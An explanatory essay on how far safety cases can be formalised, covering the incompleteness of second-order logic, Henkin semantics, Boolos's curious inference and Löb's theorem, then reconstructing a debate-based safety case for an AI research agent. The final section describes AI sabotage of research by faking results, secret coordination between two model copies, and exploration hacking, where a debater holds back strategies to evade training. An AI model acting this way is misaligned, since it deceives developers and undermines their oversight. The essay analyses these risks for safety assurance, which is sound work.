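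### From arithmetic to validity

Let P be the three axioms joined by "and", and let S be a sentence about adding and multiplying whole numbers, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Then S is true exactly when P → S is valid.

Suppose S is true. In a domain where P is false, P → S is true because P is false. A domain where P is true is a copy of the whole numbers, so S is true there too. P → S is therefore true in every domain. If S is false, P is true and S is false in the whole numbers, so P → S is not valid.

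This equivalence depends on categoricity. The first-order Peano axioms have unintended models, and an arithmetical sentence that is true of the whole numbers can be false in one of them. Such a sentence does not follow from the axioms.

We can also remove the symbols for zero and successor by replacing them with variables and putting "for every" in front, much as an author might replace "the control system" with "any system". The Open Logic Project points out that the resulting sentence of pure logic is valid exactly when the original was. Second-order logic therefore has this difficulty even without axioms about a particular subject.

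### Why no program can list the valid sentences

Koch and Kirst complete the proof with equations such as x² = 3y² + 2, where x and y must be whole numbers. This equation has no solution, because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and the right-hand side leaves 2. A program that only tried pairs of numbers would search forever without showing that no solution exists.

Suppose there were a sound, complete and checkable second-order calculus. We could then run two programs side by side on any equation of this kind. One would try numbers until it found a solution. The other would list everything the calculus derives until it printed "P → the equation has no solution". The first program finds a solution if there is one. If there is none, the sentence is valid, so a complete calculus derives it and the second program eventually prints it. Because the calculus is sound, the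 second program never prints the sentence when the equation has a solution.

The two programs together would determine whether any such equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no program can do this for every equation, so the calculus cannot exist. Koch and Kirst checked the argument in Coq, a proof assistant. They believe theirs was the first machine-checked treatment of general second-order logic.

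The Open Logic Project ends the proof differently, using a theorem of Tarski's. A complete calculus would let a program list all the true sentences of arithmetic, and an arithmetical formula can describe what any program lists. Some formula would therefore pick out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. Tarski showed that no such formula exists, because we could use it to construct a sentence that is true if and only if it is not true.

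Gödel's method also produces a specific valid sentence that a given calculus does not derive. Let K be any sound and checkable second-order calculus. Since a program can check K's derivations, arithmetic can express the claim that K derives a given sentence. Gödel's construction gives an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when K does not derive P → G.

1. Suppose K derives P → G.
2. K is sound, so P → G is valid, and G is true.
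3. G is true only if K does not derive P → G, which contradicts line 1.
4. So K does not derive P → G. That makes G true, and P → G valid.

We could add P → G to K as a new axiom. The larger calculus would still be sound and checkable, so the same construction would give another valid sentence that it cannot prove.

### Compactness

The compactness theorem, which showed that first-order logic cannot define reachability, is false for second-order logic. The Open Logic Project gives a short counterexample, an infinite list of sentences:

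- The domain is finite.
- The domain has at least one member.
- The domain has at least two members.
- The domain has at least three members, and so on without end.

First-order logic can express every sentence on this list except the one about being finite. In second-order logic, a domain is finite if no function from the domain to itself gives different members different values without reaching every member. Adding 1 gives different whole numbers different values but never gives 0, so the whole numbers are infinite.

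The sentences in any finite selection from the list can all be true together. If the selection goes up to "at least 100 members", a domain with 100 members satisfies it. But no domain satisfies the whole list, because a finite domain has some number n of members and the list includes "at least n + 1 members".

A contradiction therefore follows from the whole list but not from any finite part of it. Every derivation is finite and can use only finitely many of the sentences, so no sound calculus can derive the contradiction. Koch and Kirst point out that this holds whether or not the calculus is checkable.

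This proof of incompleteness is much shorter than the one with equations, but it establishes less. *Incompleteness of SOL* (Tennant, 2021) reproduces a mailing-list exchange in which Kirst asked how the two arguments compare, and Richard Kimberly Heck replied that the failure of compactness is a somewhat weak reason to call the logic incomplete, because a proof from infinitely many premises is an artificial idea. The shorter proof leaves open whether a calculus could derive everything that follows from finitely many premises. A safety case has finitely many premises, so only the longer proof applies to it.

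*Consequences of a Goedel's misjudgment* (2015) takes the opposite view of the two arguments. According to a commentary it quotes, Gödel reasoned that second-order Peano arithmetic is categorical, so a complete higher-order logic would yield axioms that settle every arithmetical question, which his incompleteness theorem rules out. The paper objects that the incompleteness theorem does not apply to second-order arithmetic under standard semantics. It accepts that the logic is incomplete, but attributes this only to compactness and a related theorem about the sizes of models.

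The objection is right that Gödel's theorem concerns theories whose consequences a program can list, and that no program can list everything that follows from PA2. But the standard proof assumes, for the sake of argument, that a complete calculus exists, and applies the theorem only to what that calculus derives, which a program can list. It then uses the assumption of completeness to equate what the calculus derives with what follows from PA2.

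The failure of the theorem about the sizes of models would not rule out a complete set of axioms and rules by itself either. The theorem states that if a countable set of first-order sentences has an infinite model, it has a countable one, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorem fails when we add the quantifier "there are uncountably many" to first-order logic, yet that extension has a completeness theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

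### A valid sentence that set theory cannot identify

Some second-order sentences raise a harder problem than arithmetic does. Cantor showed in 1874 that the whole numbers and the real numbers can't be paired one-to-one, so there is more than one infinite size. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that the real numbers have the next infinite size after the whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes it as one of the most central open problems in set theory.

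Second-order logic can compare the sizes of collections because it can quantify over functions, which can pair off their members. It can express both "X has the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers" and "X has the size of the real numbers". Let C be the sentence that every X has the first size if and only if it has the second. *Overgeneration in the Higher Infinite* notes that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that C is valid if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true.

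If the hypothesis is false, "not C" is still not valid. The Open Logic Project explains that a countable domain has no sets of either size, so C is true there whether or not the hypothesis is true. It therefore gives a separate sentence, D, that is valid exactly when the hypothesis is false, so one of C and D must be valid.

ZFC cannot determine which of C and D is valid. Cohen's work in 1963 established that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis. Suppose a calculus derived C, and ZFC could prove that calculus sound. The derivation could be checked in ZFC, so ZFC would prove that C is valid and therefore prove the continuum hypothesis. If the calculus derived D instead, ZFC would disprove the hypothesis. Any calculus that derives whichever of the two is valid therefore needs a justification that goes beyond the usual axioms of mathematics.

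Kreisel argued that second-order set theory settles the continuum hypothesis, since one answer or the other follows from its axioms. *Categorical large cardinals and the tension between categoricity and set-theoretic reflection* (2020) replies that we have no complete proof system for finding out which one, and calls this kind of completeness illusory. We decide what follows by asking what is true of all sets, so any uncertainty about sets also affects how we interpret the logic.

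Even a machine supplied with every truth of arithmetic could not list the valid second-order sentences. If it could, some second-order formula about whole numbers would pick out the code numbers of those sentences, and Hintikka and Montague proved that no such formula exists. Safety arguments are unlikely to depend on the sizes of infinite sets, though. They are more likely to involve claims about whether a search or a program ever stops, like the claims about equations.

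### Three limits that people confuse

"Incomplete" describes both logics and theories, and people often confuse either meaning with "undecidable". Smith (2010) answered a reader of the website AskPhilosophers who had heard second-order logic called incomplete and wanted to know how that related to Gödel's theorem about arithmetic.

| Limit | What it forbids | Where it holds | Where it does not hold |
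|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness of a logic | A sound, checkable calculus that derives every valid sentence | Second-order logic under standard semantics | First-order logic |
| Incompleteness of a theory | Deriving either S or "not S" from the theory's axioms for every sentence S in its language | First-order Peano arithmetic | The first-order theory of real closed fields |
| Undecidability of a logic | A program that determines, for every sentence, whether it is valid | First-order and second-order logic | The logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone |

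A theory can be incomplete even if its logic is complete. If first-order Peano arithmetic derives neither S nor "not S", then S is true in some models of its axioms and false in others. Neither sentence follows from the axioms, so the calculus has not failed to derive a consequence of them, and settling S requires adding an axiom.

Once the reviewers withdraw the hazard sign-off, Rushby's control-system axioms are an incomplete theory in this sense, because the remaining axioms are compatible with both a safe system and an unsafe one. A better hazard analysis might settle whether the system is safe, but better inference rules would not.

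All models of second-order Peano arithmetic (PA2) are isomorphic, so for every arithmetical sentence S, either S or "not S" follows from the axioms. But any sound and checkable calculus fails to derive some of what follows from them.

A problem is undecidable if no program can correctly answer "yes" or "no" in every case. First-order validity is undecidable even though the logic is complete. A systematic search will eventually find a derivation of any valid first-order sentence, but it may run forever on one that is not valid, and nobody can tell in general whether to keep waiting. In second-order logic, the search can also run forever on a valid sentence. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that no algorithm can verify the safety of AGI in general is about undecidability, so finding a logic with a complete calculus would not answer it.

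Second-order quantifiers do not always cause these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1962 Büchi proved one second-order theory of the whole numbers decidable, which means a program can determine whether any given sentence in its language is true. The language has quantifiers over sets of numbers but not over relations or functions, and it has a symbol for adding 1 but none for addition or multiplication. It can express the induction axiom but not equations like x² = 3y² + 2, so the proof of incompleteness does not apply to it.

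## Can a particular second-order safety argument still be fully formalised?

A particular second-order safety argument can usually be fully formalised, because the developer only needs a sound and checkable calculus that captures that argument. Another argument could use a different calculus. The incompleteness theorem rules out a single such calculus that captures every valid second-order argument.

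Every valid argument can be derived in some sound and checkable calculus. Suppose a conclusion C follows from an argument's premises, but a sound and checkable calculus K does not derive it from them. We can add the sentence "if the premises hold, C holds" to K as an axiom. The larger calculus is still sound because this sentence is valid, and a program can still check derivations because it only has to recognise one more axiom. C then follows from the premises by modus ponens.

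This trick gives reviewers nothing to check. An author could do the same with an invalid argument, and the derivation would look just as good. Reviewers can't tell that the new axiom is valid unless they already know that the argument is.

### When an added axiom helps

An added axiom is useful if reviewers can assess it without first deciding whether to accept the conclusion. For example, the designer of the counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step could add the axiom "the counter never reaches 7" or "there is a set that contains exactly the even numbers". Someone who doubts that the counter is safe has no reason to accept the first axiom, but could accept the second, which is not about counters or safety and which mathematicians already relied on before the counter was built.

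Even the sentences that Gödel's method constructs can have this kind of proof. We inferred from the soundness of the calculus K that such a sentence, G, is true. If we add the axiom that whatever K derives about the whole numbers is true, the larger calculus can derive G by the same reasoning. A reviewer could judge whether K is trustworthy without knowing about G.

Nobody has proved that every convincing argument can be derived from axioms that are credible on their own, and "convincing" is too vague for such a proof. In practice, though, proof assistants have checked a great deal of mathematics, including Koch and Kirst's proof that second-order logic is incomplete.

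### Comprehension and choice

The usual second-order calculus consists of the rules of first-order logic, similar rules for quantifiers over properties, and two groups of axioms. The comprehension axioms state that every formula φ defines a property:

∃R ∀x (R(x) ↔ φ(x))

The formula φ must not contain R. Otherwise φ could be "not R(x)", and the axiom would be a contradiction, because R would hold of exactly the things it does not hold of. There are infinitely many comprehension axioms, one for each such formula, but a program can recognise them by their shape.

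The proof about the counter used comprehension when it replaced the variable X with "is even". *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) explains that higher-order provers generally do not need comprehension axioms because the property can be written directly in their language. The expression λx. φ(x) stands for the property of satisfying φ, and the prover can use it as R.

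A choice axiom combines many separate choices into one function. Suppose a vehicle has at least one safe action in every situation. Its engineers want a strategy, meaning a function F that gives a safe action for each situation:

∀x ∃y Safe(x, y) → ∃F ∀x Safe(x, F(x))

If the actions are numbered, comprehension is enough, because F can pick the safe action with the lowest number. The choice axiom is for cases where no formula determines which action to pick. Arguments about actual controllers should rarely need it, since a controller has to follow a rule that somebody could write down.

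### Translating the argument into set theory

Another option is to express the argument in first-order set theory. "Every property of states" becomes "every set of states", and the quantifier is first-order because sets are among the objects that the theory's variables range over. The informal proof that the conclusion is true wherever the premises are true then becomes a derivation from the axioms of set theory.

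*Second Order Logic* describes a smaller step in the same direction. We use lower-case variables for individuals and upper-case variables for collections of them, and add axioms about which collections exist. The resulting system is first-order, but it has the same theorems as the usual second-order calculus.

Full set theory can prove some safety claims that the usual second-order calculus cannot. For example, suppose a program searches through every derivation from the second-order Peano axioms in that calculus and opens a valve if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the valve stays shut, but the calculus cannot derive from them that it will. Set theory can prove that it will, because it can prove that some collection of numbers and sets of numbers satisfies all the axioms.

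The translation works because set theory has more than enough sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls second-order logic arguably weaker than set theory, since its quantifiers range over one limited domain at a time. Some second-order arguments still have no derivation in ZFC, including some whose validity depends on the continuum hypothesis, but an argument about a braking system is unlikely to depend on it.

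### Henkin's completeness theorem

Second-order logic has a complete calculus if we change what "every property" means. Henkin (1950), in *Completeness in the Theory of Types*, allowed models in which the phrase covers only the properties in a given collection. The collection has to include whatever a formula can define from its members. For example, if it contains the relation "hazard x can damage component y", it must also contain the property "can damage some component". Henkin proved that the usual axioms and rules derive every sentence that is true in all such models.

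This is compatible with the incompleteness theorem because fewer sentences are valid under Henkin's definition. His models include the standard ones, whose collection contains every property, and many others. A valid sentence must be true in all of them, that is, under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "all the allowable meanings" of the phrase about every set.

If a safety argument has a derivation, nobody has to choose between the two semantics, because the conclusion is true in every Henkin model of the premises and therefore in every standard one.

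If the conclusion cannot be derived from the premises, Henkin's theorem guarantees a model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For the program with the valve, there is a model in which the valve opens only at a step that comes after all of the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. An engineer would dismiss this model because no real program reaches such a step, but would be relying on an assumption about time that the calculus does not fully capture. The author therefore has to find an acceptable axiom that rules the model out. Set theory provides such axioms for this program.

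Developers of higher-order provers use Henkin's models as their benchmark. *Model Existence for Higher Order Logic* (Benzmüller and Kohlhase, 1997) says that standard semantics gives no sensible notion of completeness, because no calculus could achieve it, and that Henkin models therefore set the standard for what a calculus should be able to prove.

### Claims that a program can decide

In some second-order languages, such as Büchi's language for sets of whole numbers, a program can determine whether any given claim is true. The numbers can represent moments, and a set can represent the moments at which something happens.

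Suppose a crossing has two traffic lights, one green and one red at the start, and each press of a button switches both. The claim is that both lights are never green at once, whatever the pattern of presses. Let P be the set of moments at which somebody presses the button, and let A and B be the moments at which each light is green. The rules are:

- **Start:** A contains 0, and B does not.
- **Switching:** if P contains t, then A contains t + 1 exactly when A does not contain t. The same holds for B.
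- **No press:** if P does not contain t, then A contains t + 1 exactly when A contains t. The same holds for B.

The claim is that for all sets P, A and B that satisfy these rules, no moment belongs to both A and B. It covers infinitely many patterns of presses, so a program could not test them one by one. Büchi's method converts the rules and the negated claim into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the three sets moment by moment. The method then checks whether the automaton accepts at least one sequence. It accepts none, because exactly one light is green at the start and every press preserves this.

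At least one assurance-case tool, Trusta, already has access to a method of this kind. It handles claims about abstract sets with the solver MONA, which decides whether sentences are true in a version of Büchi's language restricted to finite sets.

This approach limits which claims can be expressed. For example, the language cannot express that as many people have pressed the button as cars have passed, because it cannot compare totals that have no fixed limit. Deciding a claim can also take far too long, since the worst-case running time grows faster than any exponential tower of fixed height.

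### What an incomplete prover can get wrong

Isabelle/HOL and PVS use higher-order calculi that are sound for standard semantics but cannot be complete. If the axioms of a safety case are true, these calculi will not derive a false safety claim from them, but they may fail to derive a true one. That could delay a safe system or make its developers look for another argument, but either outcome is much better than certifying a dangerous system.

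When a prover finds no proof, either the claim does not follow, the search missed a derivation, or the claim follows but the calculus cannot derive it. A countermodel, in which the premises hold and the claim does not, shows that the claim does not follow. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) describes how students use two Isabelle tools side by side, Sledgehammer to look for proofs and Nitpick to look for countermodels.

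One of their examples is Gödel's argument for the existence of God. It is at least second-order, because it defines a God-like being as one that has every positive property. Provers used the three definitions and five axioms of a later version to derive that a God-like being necessarily exists, and Nitpick found a model showing that those axioms are consistent. A prover called LEO-II found a previously unnoticed contradiction in Gödel's original axioms. The later version is fully formalised, but it has probably persuaded few atheists, since they can reject an axiom.

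### Boolos's curious inference

Writing an argument in first-order logic can have drawbacks, even though this logic has a complete calculus and so might seem the safer choice whenever it can express the argument. The logician George Boolos published an argument in 1987 that shows this. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2022) reproduces it. The symbol s can be read as "add 1", so ssss1 is 5.

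1. For every n, f(n, 1) = s1.
2. For every x, f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x).
3. For every n and every x, f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x)).
4. D(1) is true.
5. Whenever D(x) is true, so is D(sx).
6. Therefore, D(f(ssss1, ssss1)) is true.

Suppose D(x) means that a system is safe at step x. The first three premises define a function f. Premise 4 is then that the system is safe at step 1, and premise 5 is that each step preserves safety. The conclusion is that the system is safe at step f(5, 5). Every invariant relies on this kind of reasoning, and the problem with it here becomes apparent only when one works out some values of f.

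| n | f(n, 1) | f(n, 2) | f(n, 3) | f(n, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A tower of 65,536 twos |

The first row doubles x, and the second raises 2 to the power x. The third row gives towers of powers, so f(3, 3) is 2 to the power 2², or 16. The last number in the table is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

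The premises and the conclusion are all first-order, and the conclusion follows from the premises, so by Gödel's completeness theorem there must be a first-order derivation. The obvious one starts from D(1) and uses premise 5 repeatedly to get D(2), D(3) and so on, up to D(f(5, 5)). It can't be written down, because it has more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

According to Ketland, Boolos also proved that even the shortest derivation in the system of a standard logic textbook contains at least f(4, 4) symbols, the number in the bottom right corner of the table. Benzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain that proving lemmas along the way does not solve this problem for the first-order version, because the necessary lemma quantifies over properties and so cannot be stated in first-order logic.

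### The short proof

Second-order logic can express the argument. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. N is the set of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof shows that if x and y are in N, then so is f(x, y).

1. N is itself inductive. It contains 1 because every inductive set does, and if x is in every inductive set, so is sx. N therefore contains 1, s1, ss1, sss1 and ssss1.
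2. The set of things with property D is inductive, by premises 4 and 5. Everything in N therefore has D.
3. Let M be the set of all n such that f(n, y) is in N for every y in N. We want to show that M is inductive.
4. M contains 1. To see this, consider the set of all y for which f(1, y) is in N. It contains 1, because f(1, 1) is s1. If it contains y, it also contains sy, because f(1, sy) is only two more than f(1, y). So this set is inductive and contains everything in N.
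5. If M contains n, it contains sn. Consider the set of all y for which f(sn, y) is in N. It contains 1, because f(sn, 1) is s1. If it contains y, then f(sn, y) is in N. Since n is in M, f(n, f(sn, y)) is also in N, and by premise 3 this is f(sn, sy). So this set is inductive too.
6. M is therefore inductive, so it contains everything in N. In particular, it contains ssss1.
7. It follows that f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N, and by step 2 it has D.

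The proof never calculates f(5, 5). A comprehension axiom supplies each set it uses, including N, whose definition quantifies over all sets. A first-order proof could also be short if it assumed some set theory, but that would add axioms about sets to Boolos's five premises.

Computers have checked several versions of this proof. In 2007 Benzmüller and Brown encoded it in the proof assistants Mizar and Omega at about Boolos's level of detail. Ketland's 2022 work contains two versions for Isabelle/HOL, one that follows Boolos closely in eighteen lemmas and one that uses fourteen.

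Later in 2022, provers found the proof almost without help. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave several of them the five premises and two definitions, one of "inductive" and one of what it means for f(x, y) to be in N. E found a proof with 45 inferences in 13.8 seconds, while Zipperposition took 85.7 seconds and Leo-III took 231. When the researchers combined the definitions into a single comprehension axiom, E took 0.2 seconds, but none of the other provers solved that version.

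The provers found the lemmas themselves, but someone had to supply the definitions, and every prover failed without them. In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, a companion to that work, Sledgehammer also timed out when given only the premises and succeeded once it had the definitions. The companion also contains a lemma that looks plausible but is too general because it does not require y to be in N, and Nitpick found a countermodel to it.

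These provers rarely generate definitions because they were developed from first-order methods that avoid intermediate lemmas. Their developers suggested in 2022 that machine learning might help. For now, an engineer whose safety argument resembles Boolos's will probably have to supply the useful definition, as the designer of the counter has to think of "is even".

### Ordinary arguments with very long first-order proofs

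Boolos's function is exotic, but *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) gives everyday examples of the same problem. In one of them, 100 people in a room each live in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street, so at least two of them share a house. First-order logic can express this without mentioning numbers, by stating that there is a first person, a different second person and so on. Ketland estimates that the shortest derivation in this style would probably have more than 100 million symbols.

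A safety argument about 100 vehicles and 99 charging bays would have the same form. It is obviously valid, and its proof takes only a few lines if we can use numbers, sets and functions. Gödel noticed in 1936 that, in general, moving to the next higher order of logic makes new statements provable and also shortens infinitely many of the old proofs by an extraordinary amount.

Completeness is therefore a poor guide to how useful a calculus is to a reviewer. Boolos's conclusion has a derivation of a page or two in an incomplete second-order calculus, but its derivation in a complete first-order calculus is too long for anyone to write out.

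### Trusting the calculus

A machine-checked derivation establishes its conclusion only if the calculus is sound, and the calculus itself cannot remove this assumption. Löb's theorem (1955) applies to any consistent, checkable calculus K that can express enough arithmetic to describe its own derivations. For any sentence S, K derives "if K derives S, then S" only when K already derives S.

If K could derive its own soundness, it would derive "if K derives 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, K would then derive 0 = 1, and so would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a closely related result, which shows that K cannot derive its own consistency.

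If a developer offered a calculus's proof of its own soundness, it would be weak evidence anyway, because an inconsistent calculus can prove every statement, including that it is sound.

We can prove K sound in a stronger theory, but then we have to trust the stronger theory. As *Second Order Logic* explains, first-order set theory can prove that no step of classical logic leads from truth to falsehood in any model that is a set. It can also prove second-order arithmetic consistent. It cannot prove that any set is a model of set theory itself, so it cannot establish its own consistency in this way. We could add an axiom that such a set exists, but the same question would arise about the enlarged theory.

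At some point people have to accept a calculus based on their understanding of its rules and its track record. Mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and finding one would undermine much of mathematics as well as the safety case. There is very little doubt about the soundness of the calculus compared with the premise that engineers have found every hazard. A bug in the checking software is a more realistic concern than an unsound calculus. But a case that claims to state every assumption should state that the calculus is sound and that the checking software works correctly.

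### Is second-order logic really set theory?

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that second-order logic was not really logic. He called it "set theory in sheep's clothing", a phrase *Second Order Logic* quotes in discussing whether comprehension axioms should count as logical. These axioms state that certain things exist, whereas logic is supposed to apply to any subject without assuming much about what exists. Quine also objected that second-order logic has no complete proof system.

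Boolos replied in the 1980s that quantifying over properties need not involve sets. For example, "Some critics admire only one another" means that there are some critics, each of whom admires only others among them. We can understand this without believing in an additional object, the set of those critics. Boolos read second-order quantifiers in this plural way, as "there are some things such that". One advantage is that we can talk about all the sets that are not members of themselves, even though there is no set of them.

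The plural reading works best for properties of single things. A strategy is a function that relates situations to actions, so "there are some things" does not cover it directly. We can treat each pair of a situation and an action as one thing and say that there are some pairs, but a claim about every attacker's strategy then needs a small assumption that Boolos's reply does not provide, namely that pairs exist.

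Stewart Shapiro, in *Foundations without Foundationalism* (1991), accepts more of Quine's description but denies that it is an objection. He argues that there is no sharp border between logic and mathematics. Mathematicians talk about the whole numbers as one definite structure, which second-order logic, unlike first-order logic, can describe. On this view, the lack of a complete calculus is acceptable because no logic that can describe this structure has one.

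The philosopher Bob Hale proposed restricting second-order logic's quantifiers to sets that somebody could define (discussed in Fernandes 2022). He wanted to answer Quine's charge that the logic makes "staggering existential assumptions". This restriction would hardly affect the proofs about the counter or Boolos's function, which use only explicitly defined sets.

The dispute may also be narrower than it looks. In *Second order logic or set theory*, Väänänen (2012) compares two seemingly conflicting views of mathematics, one based on second-order logic and the other on set theory, and concludes that it is very hard to find any real difference between them.

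An assurance case can proceed no matter who is right, provided its author states which principles about sets or properties it uses. Existing tools make this easy to overlook. PVS can list the axioms behind a proof, but the list will not include comprehension, because it is built into PVS's notation for defining properties. A reviewer who shares Quine's doubts about Boolos's proof would have to look at the definition of N instead.

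## How much of a safety case for an advanced AI model can be written as axioms and rules today?

The designer of a traffic light can write down exactly what it does at each press of a button. The developers of a large neural network have a complete description of it too, in billions of numbers, but they cannot tell from those numbers whether it will deceive them. Their axioms therefore have to describe how they trained the network, how it performed in tests and what it can access while it runs. Buhl and colleagues sketched such a safety case in 2025, and they describe it as the first detailed one to argue that an AI system will not do serious harm even though it is capable of it.

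### A safety case based on debate

The system in the sketch is a language-model agent that does AI research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. Developers send in a question, and the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper that would have taken a person one or two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy, the oracle, discusses research plans with the developers but cannot run code.

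People may be unable to judge the work of a system that is more capable than they are. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. In the version Buhl and colleagues consider, a prover, Alice, breaks her answer into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each one a probability. The designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both. Debate also evaluates the agent's actions during deployment, and the developers retrain the agent every few steps.

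The case needs a definition of successful training. A policy determines how a debater plays in every possible debate. Two policies are in approximate global equilibrium if neither debater could gain more than a small amount of expected reward by switching to any other policy.

### Deriving the top claim

The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Four key claims support it for the agent. Let a be the trained agent, err(a) its error rate at the end of training and peak(a) its highest error rate during deployment. Eq means "is in approximate global equilibrium", and ε is slightly larger than ε′.

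1. Eq(a). Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. Premise.
2. ∀p (Eq(p) → err(p) ≤ ε′). Anything in such an equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Premise.
3. err(a) ≤ ε′ → peak(a) ≤ ε. If the agent starts with so few mistakes, its error rate will not drift past ε. Premise.
4. peak(a) ≤ ε → Safe(a). With an error rate of at most ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Premise.
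5. Eq(a) → err(a) ≤ ε′. From line 2, with a in place of p.
6. err(a) ≤ ε′. From lines 1 and 5.
7. peak(a) ≤ ε. From lines 3 and 6.
8. Safe(a). From lines 4 and 7.

An author needs two more premises to reach the top claim. The first is that the oracle is safe, and the second is that the combination of agent and oracle is safe if each of them is. Buhl and colleagues leave both to separate arguments. The second premise would have to rule out secret coordination between the two copies.

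The derivation is easy, but writing it required some repairs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they call some steps deductive even though the subclaims do not strictly imply the claim, because the subclaims could be rephrased so that they do. For example, their third claim is that the error rate will not drift past ε during deployment. Taken literally, that is already line 7, which would make lines 1 and 2 and the research behind them unnecessary. Line 3 therefore restates the claim as a conditional, so that the derivation needs lines 1 and 2.

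They also give two versions of the second claim, with ε′ in their list of key claims and ε in the passage that defends it. "At most ε" is too weak for line 3, which needs "at most ε′". A proof checker would flag this slip, which most readers would miss.

At the next level down, three claims support line 1: efficient debaters in equilibrium exist, training has reached a local equilibrium (where small changes help neither debater), and this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. The last two claims together imply line 1, so a prover would report the existence claim as unused. Reviewers would still want it, because training can only find such debaters if they exist.

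### Counting bad actions

Line 4 depends on how many bad actions the agent takes in one run. Buhl and colleagues suppose that effective sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, and argue that the agent makes errors too rarely to reach that number. They propose to support this claim by calculating the expected number of bad actions.

Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and Z is 50. The agent then takes ten bad actions per run on average, well below 50. But it could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. The average would still be ten, and the agent would have sabotaged a fifth of the research. An average of ten guarantees only that the probability of 50 or more bad actions in a run is at most 10/50, or 20%. Because a low average does not limit errors in every run, the safety case needs a separate premise that does. Frequent retraining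 might make that premise true.

Buhl and colleagues also give a mathematical bound for a version of the case in which harm comes in degrees. Let ρ be the largest loss any one decision can cause, k the number of steps between retraining, and T the total number of steps. The total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T + ρε′T. When this is averaged over all the steps, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′, so running the system for longer does not remove the harm from errors that debate fails to catch. The case works only if ρ is small, which is why Buhl and colleagues limit it to "low-stakes" settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage.

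### What kind of premises are they?

The table sorts the main premises and definitions. M is a hypothetical debate that covers every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge consulted on every branch. Nobody could run M, so the case includes an argument that the much shorter real debates reach almost the same answers. Exploration hacking is when a debater avoids trying certain well-rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them.

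| Premise | Kind | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty means giving correct answers | Definition | None needed |
| The meaning of "approximate global equilibrium" | Definition | None needed |
| Efficient debaters in equilibrium exist | Mathematical result | A proof that the developer must supply |
| Debaters in equilibrium give the answers of a slightly altered M | Mathematical result | A proof that the developer must supply |
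| Slight alterations to M rarely change its answers | Mathematical or empirical | None yet |
| Training has converged | Empirical claim | Further training brings little improvement |
| The debaters are not exploration hacking | Empirical claim | Only ideas for future methods |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Empirical claim | Trial debates |
| The simulated judge matches the human ones | Empirical claim | Tests of whether it is able to deceive |
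| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle to equilibrium | Judgement | "Mostly a hunch" |
| The listed routes to harm are the only ones | Judgement | Threat modelling with experts |
| Sabotage takes at least Z bad actions | Judgement | Threat modelling |

A proof assistant could check the mathematical results once somebody has proved them, but a formal version would have to include the empirical claims and judgements as axioms.

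### Every policy

The definition of equilibrium ranges over policies. Let f be Alice's policy, g Bob's, u and v their expected rewards, and δ a small number. Then f and g are in approximate equilibrium when

∀f′ (u(f′, g) ≤ u(f, g) + δ) and ∀g′ (v(f, g′) ≤ v(f, g) + δ).

Quantifying over every policy, like quantifying over an attacker's strategies, is second-order if the author treats situations as the individuals. The claim that efficient debaters exist also quantifies over policies, but one example proves it. To rule out exploration hacking, a developer must show that no untried strategy would have earned the debaters much more.

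An author can also state the equilibrium in first-order logic. Buhl and colleagues define it over policies or over model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, which is a finite number. Treating each setting as an individual avoids the incompleteness of second-order logic, but no computer could try all those settings.

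The author must also use the same range of policies throughout. If "every policy" covers only the settings of one network, line 1 is easier to establish because there are fewer alternatives to beat. But more pairs of debaters then count as in equilibrium, and line 2 requires all of them to be honest. Suppose a mathematician proves line 2 for every policy a computer could run in reasonable time, and engineers test line 1 only against settings of their own network. Eq then has two meanings, and the derivation fails in the same way as the one about the Desert Bank.

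### Why the argument is weak

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They see a major gap in the lack of exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not holding back. Without such evidence, line 1 has little support. They suggest freezing Alice's policy and training Bob further against it. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not exploration hacking. But this tests her only against the strategies that Bob finds during the extra training.

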